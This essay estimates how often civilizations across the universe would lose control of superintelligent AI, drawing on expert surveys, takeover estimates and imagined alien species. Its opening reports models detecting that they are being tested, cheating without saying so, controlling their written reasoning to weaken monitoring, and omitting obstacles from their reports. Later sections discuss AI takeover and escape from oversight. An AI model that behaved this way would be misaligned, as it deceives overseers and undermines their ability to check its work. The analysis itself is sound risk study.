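OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found that Astra often seemed to detect when someone was testing it. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, as quoted in Transformer.

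Other measurements from late 2026 don't show steady improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in one of the company's Opus models. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the company's newest models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two of them more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the finding that the new Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a longer trend in which more capable models have been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

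Any species that tests its machines could have this problem. A test is informative only if the machine would act the same way outside it, and a sufficiently capable machine may be able to tell when it is being tested, however its makers built it. Ordinary audits barely distinguished Hacker-Opus from an aligned model.

A species that trains its AI on its own language can read at least some of the AI's reasoning. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it cheated, but Kimi cheated without ever writing this. Transformer reports that Astra's written reasoning had become drastically less useful for monitoring, and that the model could control what it wrote in that reasoning. A species that develops AI as humans have can therefore lose this advantage as its AI improves.

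### Species without libraries

Suppose the Tesk record only numbers and diagrams, on clay, and communicate everything else by scents that fade within an hour. They could build computers with those records, but they would have no large body of text to train a machine on.

The Tesk could make one by recording their own communication. Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens for most of their pretraining, which is about 375 billion English words. A person who speaks 15,000 words a day produces about 5.5 million a year, so recording 70,000 people for a year would produce as much text. If the Tesk communicate at a similar rate and can build a device that records scents, they could collect this much by recording a single town for a year. A model that needed thirty times as much data would require recording about two million Tesk for a year.

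Such a record would be less useful in some ways. It would contain plenty of daily life, but probably fewer careful arguments about what the Tesk value, and nothing from their ancestors. The Tesk would also have to think of making it, and they might never do so if reward training gave them a capable agent first. Humans had already written their library for other reasons before anyone thought of training on it.

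A species whose members hardly communicate in symbols would have more trouble. A colony that coordinates by touch and instinct could record its members' every movement and train a machine to predict their behaviour. But as the Oru guard showed, predicting a creature's behaviour doesn't reveal what it wants.

### More or less computing power

Training an AI from scratch by reward takes a great many attempts but no existing body of writing, so it might be the easiest method for a species with enormous computing power and little writing. A species with very little computing power might work on hand-designed systems for centuries, because other methods would take more computation than it had.

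Computing power also determines how often a species can try again. Each of the four models that Tice and colleagues compared took about 20,000 hours to train on a high-end AI chip. A large company on Earth can easily pay for that, but a species that could train only one such model every ten years would need four decades for the same comparison. It would have a long time to study each model, though, and no model would be much more capable than the one before.

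AI could be more dangerous for a species that already has a lot of computing power when it discovers how to build it. Suppose each generation of models uses four times as much computing power as the last, and a model becomes able to take control when it uses about a million times as much as the first. Since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576, the eleventh generation would be the dangerous one, and a species whose computing power grows along with its models would have ten generations in which to find and correct mistakes. If another species already has a million times as much computing power as that first model used when it discovers how to build such models, its own first model could be the dangerous one.

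That species could still get its ten generations by choosing to start with small models. The Oru, with two fairly friendly teams, might manage this. If the Tesk had the spare computers, each of their eight teams would know that any of the others could skip straight to the largest model.

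## From a probability for Earth to a failure rate among civilizations

Almost every published estimate of the risk from AI is about humanity. Estimating a failure rate for civilizations in general, including the Oru and the Tesk, requires deciding how far those estimates apply elsewhere. That depends partly on what the people who gave them were estimating.

### What people on Earth have estimated

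In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports, so some must have given much higher numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

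AI Impacts asked about such outcomes in four ways. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 10% for one question and 5% for the other three. The answers weren't always consistent. In an earlier edition of the survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% from a failure to control AI but 5% from AI in general, even though the general question covers failures of control. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the mismatch.

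More recent surveys have asked about other events. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 1,022 members of the public. In May and June 2026, the panel considered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of all living people die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

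Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports on 272 experts who answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for each of 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered. The study set a much lower bar for catastrophe than LEAP did, which helps explain why its result sounds far more alarming. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough, as Slattery (2026) explains in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*.

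Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, but they had chosen to attend an event on the subject. When researchers could name any worry, only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something likelier.

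*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01% to 99.9%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that even within the LEAP panel, disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

Language models' answers vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The mean was 10.2%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost all named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. But their answers are far from independent, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

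### Extinction and takeover

None of these figures is the probability of a misaligned successor, which must take lasting control. AI could kill everyone without taking control, for instance by helping terrorists design a virus, or it could take control and leave everyone alive. People often call their estimate "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some use the term for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

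In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. This is close to a misaligned successor. If a takeover happens, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die.

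He reasons that an AI with all the power and no wish to keep humans alive would kill them as a by-product of its industry, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But sparing them would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive might be enough for it to do so. He attributes 15 percentage points of the 25% to industrial expansion, and most of the rest to violence during the takeover and to AIs that actively want to harm people. A commenter who accepts the outline of this argument gives no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little.

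In 2024 Greenblatt put the chance of takeover at about 35%. Combined with his later figure for extinction, that gives

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875,

or about a 9% chance of extinction through takeover. Someone with these views could answer one survey with 35% and another with 9% without changing their mind about anything. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, also found a large gap when using past events as a guide. The share of control over the world that one should expect AI to gain was far higher than the probability of extinction.

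Estimates that count only extinction will therefore tend to understate the risk of a misaligned successor. Those that count all AI catastrophes may overstate it because, like Garrett's, they include disasters in which AI never takes over.

### Credence and frequency

Suppose someone has a 35% credence that humanity will end with a misaligned successor. A *credence* is a degree of belief in one outcome, whereas a failure rate is a frequency, the share of many outcomes that turn out a certain way.

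Even professional forecasters can confuse the two. The LEAP team asked its panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the team's report first presented this kind of result as a probability, and the team reworded it after readers objected. A panelist could answer 23% because they were sure that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would.

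A 35% credence that alignment fails on Earth leaves open a similar choice. Alignment may be either within every civilization's reach or beyond all of them, with 35% credence that it is beyond them. Or each civilization may have its own independent 35% risk of failure. With a thousand civilizations, these possibilities compare as follows:

| | All share one fate | Each has its own risk |
|---|---|---|
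| Expected failure rate | 35% | 35% |
| Failure rate that actually occurs | 0% or 100% | Almost certainly between 30% and 40% |
| Chance that more than half fail | 35% | Practically zero |
| Chance that at least one survives | 65% | Practically 100% |

The expected rates are equal because an average of probabilities doesn't depend on whether the events are linked. If *N* civilizations build superintelligent AI, and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are one's credences that each of them fails, the expected failure rate is

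(*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

If every one of these credences is 35%, so is their average.

The expected failure rate may be enough to estimate the average share of the cosmos that misaligned AIs will control, but other questions also depend on how strongly failures are correlated across civilizations. One example is the chance that at least one civilization keeps control.

Even the average is right only if the same credence applies to every civilization as to Earth. This holds if Earth is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that one's probabilities would stay the same if Earth swapped places with any of them. Soares and Greenblatt disagreed about something like this in 2024, while discussing whether civilizations might insure each other against losing control of their AI. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit, whom nobody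 would want in their insurance pool. Greenblatt replied that a ten-year-old who had not yet started smoking would want to join, and that others might accept him. At ten, the future smoker is exchangeable with the other children as far as anyone can tell. Once people know about the tumour, his risk and the average risk can no longer be used to estimate each other.

### Difficulty, traits and luck

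Real civilizations presumably fall somewhere between having one common fate and having unconnected ones. A simple model divides the causes of failure into the shared difficulty *D*, a species' local traits *T*, and chance. For species *i*,

probability of failure = *f*(*D*, *T*ᵢ),

and chance decides whether a species with that probability actually fails.

Suppose half of all builders resemble the Oru, who have two fairly friendly teams, and half resemble the Tesk, who have eight hostile ones. Nobody knows whether alignment is easy or hard, and the two seem equally likely. The figures in this table are made up, but any others would work the same way.

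| Chance of failure | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Species like the Oru | 5% | 45% |
| Species like the Tesk | 25% | 95% |
| Average of all species | 15% | 70% |

The expected failure rate is 42.5%, halfway between 15% and 70%. But with many civilizations, the actual rate would almost certainly be close to either 15% or 70%.

Humans who had no idea which species they resembled should also give themselves a 42.5% chance of failure. If they found out that they were like the Tesk, their estimate for themselves should rise to 60%, the average of 25% and 95%. Their estimate for civilizations in general should stay at 42.5%, because they would have learned nothing about how hard alignment is. If they instead proved that alignment was hard, they would have to raise both estimates.

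A revised estimate for Earth should therefore change the estimate for other civilizations only if the reason for the revision applies to them too. A new agreement between rival companies is mainly a reason to be more hopeful about Earth, while a new theorem about proxies is a reason to revise the estimate for every species that uses them. The surveys described above combine both kinds of reason in one number.

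### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, breaks the risk to humanity into parts, some of which are more likely than others to be the same for other civilizations. It describes four main ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. In a *technical plateau*, nobody can build extremely powerful AI because the science is too difficult. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans it. If *alignment* succeeds, powerful AI exists but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity. If *oversight* succeeds, some powerful AIs have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable those AIs.

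Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where a single head is enough to survive. They estimate the chance that each safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed, then multiply the four probabilities. They do this for several imaginary people with different opinions. The last column of the table below leaves out the two plateaus, because a civilization that never builds powerful AI doesn't belong in the failure rate.

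| Chance that each safeguard works | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed | Destroyed if powerful AI is built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
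| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |

The moderate optimist and the alignment fan differ by more than a factor of three on how likely destruction is, mostly because they disagree about whether humanity will ever build powerful AI. If it is built, they put the risk at 25% and 30%.

The last column still only approximates a failure rate. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as destruction, but not an AI taking political control while otherwise leaving people a good deal of freedom. Such an AI is a misaligned successor if its makers would reject its goals, so including these cases would raise the failure rate. The paper also allows for destruction by millions of roughly human-level AIs, which would not be superintelligent.

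Whether a technical plateau exists depends mostly on physics and computation, so it is largely the same for every species, though a more able one might get past a barrier that stopped humans. A ban's success depends much more on the species. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that humanity might agree to a ban after careful reflection, because AIs persuade it to, or because an accident frightens everyone. A species with many rival groups would find agreement harder, and whether a frightening accident happens early enough is partly luck.

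Bans also change which species count toward the failure rate. If species like the Oru banned powerful AI half the time and species like the Tesk never did, two thirds of the species that built it would be like the Tesk. The expected failure rate in the earlier example would then rise from 42.5% to 48%, even though no species had become worse at alignment.

Some of the paper's reasons for not relying on alignment could apply to any technological species. Nearly any AI has a use for resources, and most makers want to keep control of their machines, so conflict over resources and control could arise on any planet. Makers also have little use for a machine that ignores them, so they will keep building until they have one that doesn't. Other reasons depend on how humans develop AI. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to train AI workers to compete for them, which wouldn't happen in a hive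 with no companies. They also doubt that the usual human method, training on people's ratings of answers, can prevent disaster in the long run, but a species that never used ratings would not have that particular problem.

Svarc's *Defending Alignment* argues that even the shared reasons are weaker than they look. A father needs some resources and power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more is always better for him. Likewise, nearly any AI might want some power without wanting so much that it destroys humanity. Svarc adds that nation-states favour some people over others and come into conflict with those others, yet nobody concludes from this alone that states will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that over thousands of years states do pose a serious risk of destroying humanity, and that humans may be unable to deter AIs far more powerful than themselves.

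This reply relies on the long period they consider, which also does much of the work in their case against oversight. Every safety measure passes through something that can fail, such as a tired supervisor or a faulty switch, and small risks add up. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that an AI escapes and takes over, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within 3,000 years is

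1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%.

The yearly risk of losing control differs between planets, even though it compounds in the same way. A species that kept it to 0.01% would have only a 26% chance of losing control over the same period of about 3,000 years. Most people who answer surveys about AI have a much shorter period in mind, often this century. Over 75 years, even the careless species, with its yearly risk of about 0.1%, would have only a 7% chance of losing control.

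### Branches of history and other planets

In 2024, Matolcsi, Soares and Greenblatt argued about how strongly civilizations' failures are correlated. Matolcsi's bargain, in which successful civilizations reward AIs that spare their makers, can work only if some civilizations succeed. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* quotes an objection from Soares about different versions of Earth. On one interpretation of quantum physics, history keeps splitting into branches in which chance events turn out differently. Soares pointed out that a 20% chance of success for humanity doesn't mean that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from now. He guessed that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", so that nearly all the branches end the same way and humans don't know which way.

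Soares explained this in the comments with an example. Someone might think it equally likely that the facts of computer science let civilization bumble its way into alignment or that they put alignment far out of reach. That person has a 50% credence in success, but the facts are the same in every branch. People are also unsure how the public will respond to arguments, or how sensibly governments will react if opinion shifts. Soares thinks these things are probably settled already too, even though nobody can predict them.

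Much of the argument was about Soares's claim that if humanity is 75 evenly balanced quantum coincidences away from success, only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², succeeds. The survivors could then barely spare a single star for all the branches that failed. Matolcsi didn't believe the odds could be that low even over five years, since a war over Taiwan, for example, could halt computer chip production. Greenblatt argued that small chance events before Soares's birth could have replaced him with someone else. Even if Soares's work lowers the risk of takeover by only one in ten billion, Greenblatt said, chance has already changed humanity's prospects by vastly more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares answered that he had meant the figure as the point where survivors can't spare a star, not as an estimate. He agreed that 75 coincidences could easily be enough if they came 50 years earlier, because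 they would change who was born.

Branches of Earth's history and civilizations on different planets have different things in common.

| What is compared | Facts of computer science | Society and its traits | Chance events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches of Earth's history from today | Same | Nearly the same | Different |
| Branches from 50 years ago | Same | Partly different | Different |
| Civilizations on different planets | Same | Different | Different |

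Soares could therefore be right that nearly every branch from today ends the same way, even if many other civilizations end differently. If Earth's politics makes failure almost certain, nearly all its branches will fail, but the Oru have different politics and might succeed.

Greenblatt then considered civilizations that seem about as competent as Earth's. He understood Soares to put the chance of takeover on Earth at about 85%, and thought Soares should still find it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of these civilizations fail. One survivor in a thousand would be enough for the bargain. If it gave up ten planets for each of the other 999 civilizations, it would lose about 10,000 in total, which is very little for a civilization that controls whole galaxies.

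His own estimate was that 30% of civilizations in a position like Earth's would avoid takeover even in the worst tenth of cases, though he said he hadn't thought about it very carefully. With a 70% failure rate in that tenth and 35% overall, the average in the other nine tenths would be

(0.35 − 0.1 × 0.7) / 0.9 = 31%.

On these figures, the shared difficulty matters, but a great deal still depends on the individual civilization.

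Soares suspected instead that failures in this group are "hypercorrelated". Much of his probability of failure comes from cases where Earth is nowhere near able to solve alignment, though a far more competent civilization could. In those cases, other civilizations like Earth's would be nowhere near able to either. An 85% risk might then consist of an 80% chance that all of them fail and a 20% chance that only a quarter fail. However many civilizations joined the bargain, there would be an 80% chance that none was left to fulfil it.

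Soares's suspicion that failures are closely linked is more plausible the more alike the civilizations are. If they all matched Earth's in ability, rivalry and kind of AI, the same difficulty with alignment could easily make them all fail. But civilizations that seem equally competent may differ in other ways that affect their risk. In the race model, changing the number of teams and their enmity moved the risk of disaster from zero to 88%, with the technology unchanged. Failures across a wide range of species are therefore unlikely to be as closely linked as Soares suspects, unless alignment is so hard that no trait makes much difference.

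### Correcting for Earth's traits

If Earth is not typical, its probability needs correcting before it can serve as an expected failure rate. The correction is easiest to make with *odds*, the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. An 85% risk for Earth gives odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.67. Soares's guess of one third for aliens gives odds of 0.5. Since

5.67 / 0.5 = 11.3,

someone who holds both views must think that Earth's odds of failure are about eleven times as bad as those of other species. The 85% is Greenblatt's reading of Soares, and Soares made the one-third guess two years earlier, so eleven is only a rough measure of what he believes.

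The same calculation works for any starting credence. The table shows the expected failure rate among civilizations, given a credence that Earth will fail and a view of how Earth's odds of failure compare with those of other civilizations.

| Credence that Earth fails | Earth's odds a third of theirs | Earth's odds the same | Earth's odds three times theirs | Earth's odds eleven times theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
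| 10% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 35% | 62% | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| 85% | 94% | 85% | 65% | 34% |

The estimated failure rate among civilizations can depend as much on how Earth compares with the others as on the risk assigned to Earth. Someone who gives Earth a 10% risk but thinks humans are unusually careful can arrive at a higher failure rate than someone who gives Earth a 35% risk but thinks humans are three times as likely to fail as most civilizations.

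Traits could make one species' odds of disaster about eleven times as bad as another's, as they do for the Tesk and the Oru in the race model. When every team knows how capable the others are and skill matters no more than risk-taking, the Tesk have an 89% risk of disaster and the Oru 42%. Soares's two figures would therefore make sense if humans resembled the Tesk and most other species resembled the Oru. Several companies and at least two powerful states are racing to build AI on Earth, which is some evidence that humans resemble the Tesk, but nobody has any evidence that most other species resemble the Oru.

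The more of the difficulty all species share, the worse Earth's traits must be to explain the gap between its failure rate and other species'. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is beyond every species. For other species to fail a third of the time overall, they can fail in only 5% of the remaining cases. Earth would have to fail in 79% of those cases to reach 85% overall, which would make its odds of failure in them about 73 times those of other species. If the chance that alignment is beyond every species were above one third, the failure rate Soares expects would be too low whatever Earth was like. His suspicion that failures are hypercorrelated can therefore fit his guess about aliens only if it applies mainly to civilizations as badly placed as he thinks Earth is, and if most civilizations are better placed.

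## Which civilizations to count and what one example can show

Anyone who says that most civilizations are better placed than Earth's has to decide which civilizations to count. The failure rate includes every species that builds superintelligent AI and weights them equally, whether a species' AI fills a thousand galaxies or never leaves home. Some questions that lead people to ask about the rate require a different way of counting.

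Suppose a hundred civilizations build superintelligent AI, and forty lose control of it. Thirty of the forty misaligned AIs spread into space and take 1,000 galaxies each. Only twenty of the sixty aligned AIs spread, because many species, like the Oru, care mainly about their home planet. Those twenty take 500 galaxies each. Suppose also that twenty of the hundred species think about distant civilizations much as some humans do, and that six of these twenty lose control of their AI.

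| What one counts | Misaligned | Aligned | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations that build superintelligent AI | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Civilizations whose AI spreads into space | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Galaxies under an AI's control | 30,000 | 10,000 | 75% |
| Civilizations that reason as humans do about distant ones | 6 | 14 | 30% |

Only the 40% figure is the failure rate. Soares needed a measure closer to the 75% figure because he wanted to know who will control the territory around a space-faring Earth. The 30% figure matters for acausal trade, which works only between agents that make decisions in similar ways.

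Nobody knows whether misaligned AIs would take more space than aligned ones, but if they did, a head start would explain little of the difference. Suppose an AI can spread at close to the speed of light for 100 million light-years before it meets anyone. If its makers delay it by 400 years to align it, it loses about one part in 80,000 of the volume it could have reached. Speed matters much more. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so an AI that travels 10% faster reaches a third more space in the same time.

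### Treating Earth as typical

The *mediocrity principle* is the rule of treating Earth as a typical member of its class until evidence shows otherwise, but it doesn't specify which class to use. In the example, someone who treats Earth as a typical builder of superintelligent AI gives it a 40% chance of failure. Someone who is sure that Earth's AI will spread into space, and treats Earth as typical of civilizations whose AI spreads, gives it a 60% chance.

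The lack of visible alien activity makes the principle harder to apply. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* points out that if AI on Earth is about to have effects visible across space, and Earth is typical, astronomers should already see such effects elsewhere, but they don't. The essay concludes that either Earth is unusual, so the rest of the universe is a poor guide to its future, or current trends in AI will level off before producing such effects. But Earth could also be typical of young civilizations, all of which see empty skies because none could arise where an AI had already taken over.

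In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Riché applies the principle to the value of a civilization's future. His *Civ-Similarity Hypothesis* is that humanity's space-faring civilization would produce about as much value per unit of resources, in expectation, as other space-faring civilizations.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* gives a best estimate that, if humanity died out, other civilizations would take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have taken. If they used those resources equally well, human extinction would lose at most 16% of the value humanity would have produced. People who care about the long-term future should then worry less about extinction and more about what humanity does if it survives, including whether it aligns its AI.

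The 84% depends on treating one's decisions as evidence about what exact copies of oneself elsewhere will do. This gives more weight to crowded universes because they contain more copies. Riché accepts that the estimate could be badly wrong without this assumption. Finnveden's older figures in *Implications of ECL* imply that if humans didn't settle the space they could reach first, others would take about two thirds of it, or about 90% if intelligence is likely to evolve again on Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Riché quotes, thinks it more likely that humans are alone in the part of the universe they can affect, in which case nobody would take their place.

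Riché argues that we should expect humanity's future to be about as valuable as the average civilization's, mainly because nobody can predict how a species' traits will affect what its descendants do with whole galaxies. Humans would therefore have to be very abnormal before anyone could expect their future to be much better or worse than average. He thinks the competitions that select a planet's most influential individuals make such abnormality less likely.

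Other writers have looked for ways in which humans may be atypical. Brian Tomasik thinks humans may be unusually compassionate. He suggests that bonobos might have built a kinder civilization than humans, but chimpanzees or killer whales might have built a much less compassionate one. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that humans have extended moral concern from their tribes to strangers and some animals, but have also committed genocide, built factory farms and shown more planned aggression than other primates. He considers any conclusion speculative because humans are the only example.

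Ignorance is a weaker argument for people who care about specifically human values, because they know that humans are more likely than aliens to hold those values. Riché grants that the hypothesis fails if only one's precise values matter, alien values are widely scattered, and humans will probably succeed at alignment.

### Similar value and equal failure rates

Two civilizations can produce similar value with very different failure rates. Let *p* be the chance that a civilization's AI is misaligned, *A* the value per galaxy if it is aligned, and *M* the value per galaxy if it is not. If the AI would take equally many galaxies either way, the expected value per galaxy is

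(1 − *p*)*A* + *pM*.

Suppose someone who judges by human values sets *M* at zero and gives an aligned human future a value of 1. If humans fail half the time, their expected value is 0.5. A species that fails only 20% of the time, and whose aligned future is worth 0.625, also has an expected value of 0.5. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis would hold for these two species, although humans fail two and a half times as often. If the Oru fail as often as humans do, but a galaxy full of reefs is worth only 0.2 by human standards, their expected value is 0.1, a fifth of humanity's.

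Riché also defines alignment differently, counting humanity's civilization as aligned if it can pursue some ideal moral value and does so. By that standard, an ocean machine that did exactly what the Oru wanted could still be a failure if what they wanted was wrong.

### MacAskill's objection

The philosopher William MacAskill responded to Riché in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written online discussion. He has some sympathy for the mediocrity principle, but finds it hard to combine with the belief that people can change how well Earth's future goes. Suppose that future has value *V*, and that if everyone worked on it they could raise it to *V*+ or lower it to *V*−. MacAskill asks which of these values applies to alien civilizations if they are as valuable as Earth's. Choosing *V* seems arbitrary to him. He would rather ask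 how Earth's prospects compare with those of a civilization drawn at random, and he thinks people could reasonably conclude that Earth's are quite a bit better or worse.

Riché replied that the choice hardly matters if the three values are within about 1% of each other. The values might differ by much more only if people became far more certain about the effects of their actions, for example as the operators choosing the first superintelligent AI's moral values.

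This reply is more convincing for one person's choices than for everyone's combined. Let *A* be the value of an aligned future, and suppose a misaligned one is worth nothing. If a joint effort cut Earth's risk of failure from 35% to 25%, the expected value would rise by 15%, from 0.65*A* to 0.75*A*. Riché's own advice to concentrate on alignment also makes little sense unless that work can make a real difference.

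He has a better defence, which is that other civilizations also have members who could improve or ruin their future. Before humans decide what to do, they can compare the average over everything they might do with the average over everything another species might do, and *V* is not arbitrary in that comparison. Once humans have made an unusual effort, they have evidence that Earth is not typical, unless other species tend to make the same effort.

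Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, objected in the same discussion that he has some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do. Riché answered that the hypothesis concerns how much value a civilization will produce, not how much anyone can change it. John then asked whether releasing a misaligned AI is much like letting another civilization take over. Riché said it is not, because an alien civilization still has a chance of aligning its AI, whereas a civilization that has released a misaligned AI has lost that chance. The mediocrity principle therefore applies to Earth only while it is unknown whether Earth will align its AI.

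### What one outcome would teach

Suppose a distant observer learns that a misaligned successor has replaced Earth's civilization. How much the observer should revise their estimate of the failure rate among other civilizations depends on how uncertain they were about that rate beforehand.

A *beta distribution* is a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown rate. It has two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work like *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary successes that the observer has already seen. The expected failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A real failure adds one to *a*, so the expected rate becomes

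(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1).

Three observers who all start with an expected rate of one half can learn very different amounts from Earth.

| Beliefs before | What they amount to | Expected rate before | After a failure on Earth | After a success on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 10) | The rate is very probably between 30% and 70% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
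| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | The rate is probably close to 0% or 100% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The expected failure rate is also the probability that the next civilization fails. An observer with a Beta(10, 10) prior thinks each civilization has about a one-half chance of failing, so Earth's failure is mostly bad luck. An observer with a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior puts nearly two thirds of the probability on rates below 1% or above 99%. This observer thinks that probably almost all civilizations fail or almost none do, so one failure is strong evidence that almost all fail.

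The same thing happens with any beliefs about the rate. If the expected rate is *m* and the observer's beliefs about it have variance *v*, a failure by a randomly chosen civilization raises the expected rate to *m* + *v*/*m*. If the observer is already certain of the rate, *v* is zero and the observer learns nothing about it from the failure.

Earth may not be a random choice, though, and an observer who knows its traits should take them into account. In the earlier made-up example, the expected failure rate was 42.5%. Species like the Oru failed 5% of the time if alignment was easy and 45% if it was hard. For species like the Tesk, the rates were 25% and 95%.

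If a species like the Oru fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.

The average failure rate is 70% if alignment is hard and 15% if it is easy, so the new expected rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 15%, or about 65%. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Species observed | Expected rate after it fails | Expected rate after it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
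| Like the Oru | 65% | 35% |
| Unknown type | 60% | 29% |
| Like the Tesk | 59% | 18% |

An observer learns most when a species well placed to solve alignment fails or a badly placed one succeeds. If humans resemble the Tesk, their success would lower the expected failure rate by about 24 points, while their failure would raise it by only 16.

### Existing before the outcome

Humans don't yet have even one outcome to learn from, but they know that they exist and that the outcome of their own AI is still ahead. Philosophers disagree about how to use this kind of evidence, and two of their rules give different answers.

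According to the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random pick from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. According to the *self-indication assumption*, people should take their existence as evidence for possibilities that contain more observers in their situation. If one possible universe contains ten times as many such observers as another, this evidence multiplies its odds relative to the other by ten.

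Suppose every civilization has one unit of observers before its AI either takes over or comes safely under control. Civilizations that control their AI go on to have another 1,000 units, and those that fail have no more. The failure rate is either 10% or 90%, and the two seem equally likely. If it is 10%, an average civilization has 901 units of observers, so one unit in 901 comes before the outcome. If it is 90%, the average is 101 units, so one unit in 101 does.

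Under self-sampling, someone whose reference class is all these observers should consider their early position about nine times as likely if the failure rate is 90% as under the low rate. Their credence in the high rate should therefore rise from 50% to 90%. This is a version of the *doomsday argument*, that our early place in history is evidence that there may not be much history to come.

The result depends on the reference class. The credence stays at 50% if the class contains only observers who live before the outcome. It also stays at 50% if misaligned AIs count as observers and a failure produces as many of them as a success produces descendants, because one unit in 1,001 then comes before the outcome at either failure rate.

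Self-indication favors neither rate in this example. Each civilization has one unit of observers before the outcome, whether or not it later fails, so both possibilities contain equally many people in humanity's position.

An AI that spreads through space can prevent later species from evolving, whether it is aligned or misaligned. The number of young civilizations then depends on the failure rate only if the two kinds of AI differ in how often they spread, how fast they spread or how much they disregard young planets.

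Suppose two species would arise in each region of space, one long before the other, and the second never appears if the first one's AI spreads. Misaligned AIs always spread, and aligned ones do so half the time. At a failure rate of 10%, the first AI spreads 55% of the time, so an average region has 1.45 young civilizations. At a rate of 90%, it spreads 95% of the time, and the region has 1.05. Self-indication would raise the credence in the low rate from 50% to

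1.45 / (1.45 + 1.05) = 58%.

If aligned AIs always spread and misaligned ones spread half the time, the 58% would apply to the high failure rate instead. Humans would therefore need to know which kind of AI leaves more room for other civilizations before they could learn anything about the failure rate from their own existence.

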